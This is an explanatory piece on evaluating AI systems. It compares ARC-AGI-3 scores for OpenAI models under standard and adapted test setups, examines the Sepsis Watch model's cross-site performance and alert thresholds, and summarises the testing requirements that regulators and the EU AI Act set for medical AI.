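The setup used to test a model can change its score by tens of points. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI system has to discover the rules and the goal for itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. That test used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, as Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) also points out. With the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%.

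ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the standard and adapted setups, which use the same games. The standard setup is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, scored up to 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. The newer model improved on these scores by 7.6 points with the standard setup and 0.1 points with the adapted one, where there was almost no room left to improve. Comparing the previous model's 62.7% with the newer model's 100% would suggest an improvement of 37 points, but those scores come from different setups.

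Both scores are valid. The standard one is fairer for comparing models from different companies, while the adapted one is a better guide for a developer who will use OpenAI's software with these features turned on. OpenAI had argued for such features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official setup (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

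### Applying the questions to Sepsis Watch

Valan and colleagues conclude that Sepsis Watch showed "strong and robust performance and portability" with little variation. The table applies the nine questions to this claim, using the more detailed figures from the paper's earlier version.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Target stated in advance? | It names the setting and the measures, but no score that would count as success |
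| What was frozen? | The Duke model, but not the threshold, which differed by site |
| Who chose the test? | A team that included Duke researchers |
| How many domains? | Four emergency departments in one health system |
| How was the model chosen? | It was already in use at Duke |
| Simple baselines? | None |
| Worst case? | The paper reports every site separately |
| Contamination? | Unlikely, since the patients came from another state and a later period |
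| Exact setup? | Hourly predictions from past records, with repeat alerts suppressed for eight hours |

The claim of little variation holds for the AUROC but not for the alerts staff would receive. When the team set each threshold so that 20% of alerts were correct, the model caught 76.2% of sepsis cases at the largest department but only 27.0% at Green, a standalone department, even though Green had the highest AUROC (0.960). The 27.0% figure exaggerates the problem, because a slightly lower threshold would catch 60% of Green's cases with 16.3% of alerts correct. Staff there would check about six alerts for each true case, compared with about four at the largest department.

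The expected workload is less certain. For the largest department, the earlier version gives 7 alerts a day in one place and 29 in another, both with 20% of alerts correct. The department had 59% of all encounters, so it probably saw five or six sepsis cases a day. Catching three-quarters of them at that precision would take over 20 alerts a day, so 29 is more plausible.

The lack of a baseline is a more serious gap. The study defines sepsis using vital signs and blood tests, and the model takes the same kinds of measurement as inputs. A simple rule that flags patients whose measurements are close to the definition's limits might also have scored well. So the study is good evidence that the model's ranking of patients transfers to one community health system. It doesn't show that a hospital needs this model or what threshold it should use, but a silent trial could help with both.

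### What regulators ask for

Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in 2025. Under these principles, developers should keep test data independent of training data, accounting for any patients, equipment or sites the two might share. They should also test devices under clinically relevant conditions and monitor them in use. The principles are non-binding guidance and set no minimum number of sites.

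The European Union's AI Act is binding, though its rules for high-risk systems take effect in stages. Article 9 requires providers to test such systems before release, against measures and thresholds set in advance. Under Article 10, the data used for training, validation and testing must reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting of the intended use, as far as that use requires. Article 15 requires providers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and Article 72 requires them to monitor its performance after release. None of these articles specifically requires an independent team to test the frozen system at a new site.
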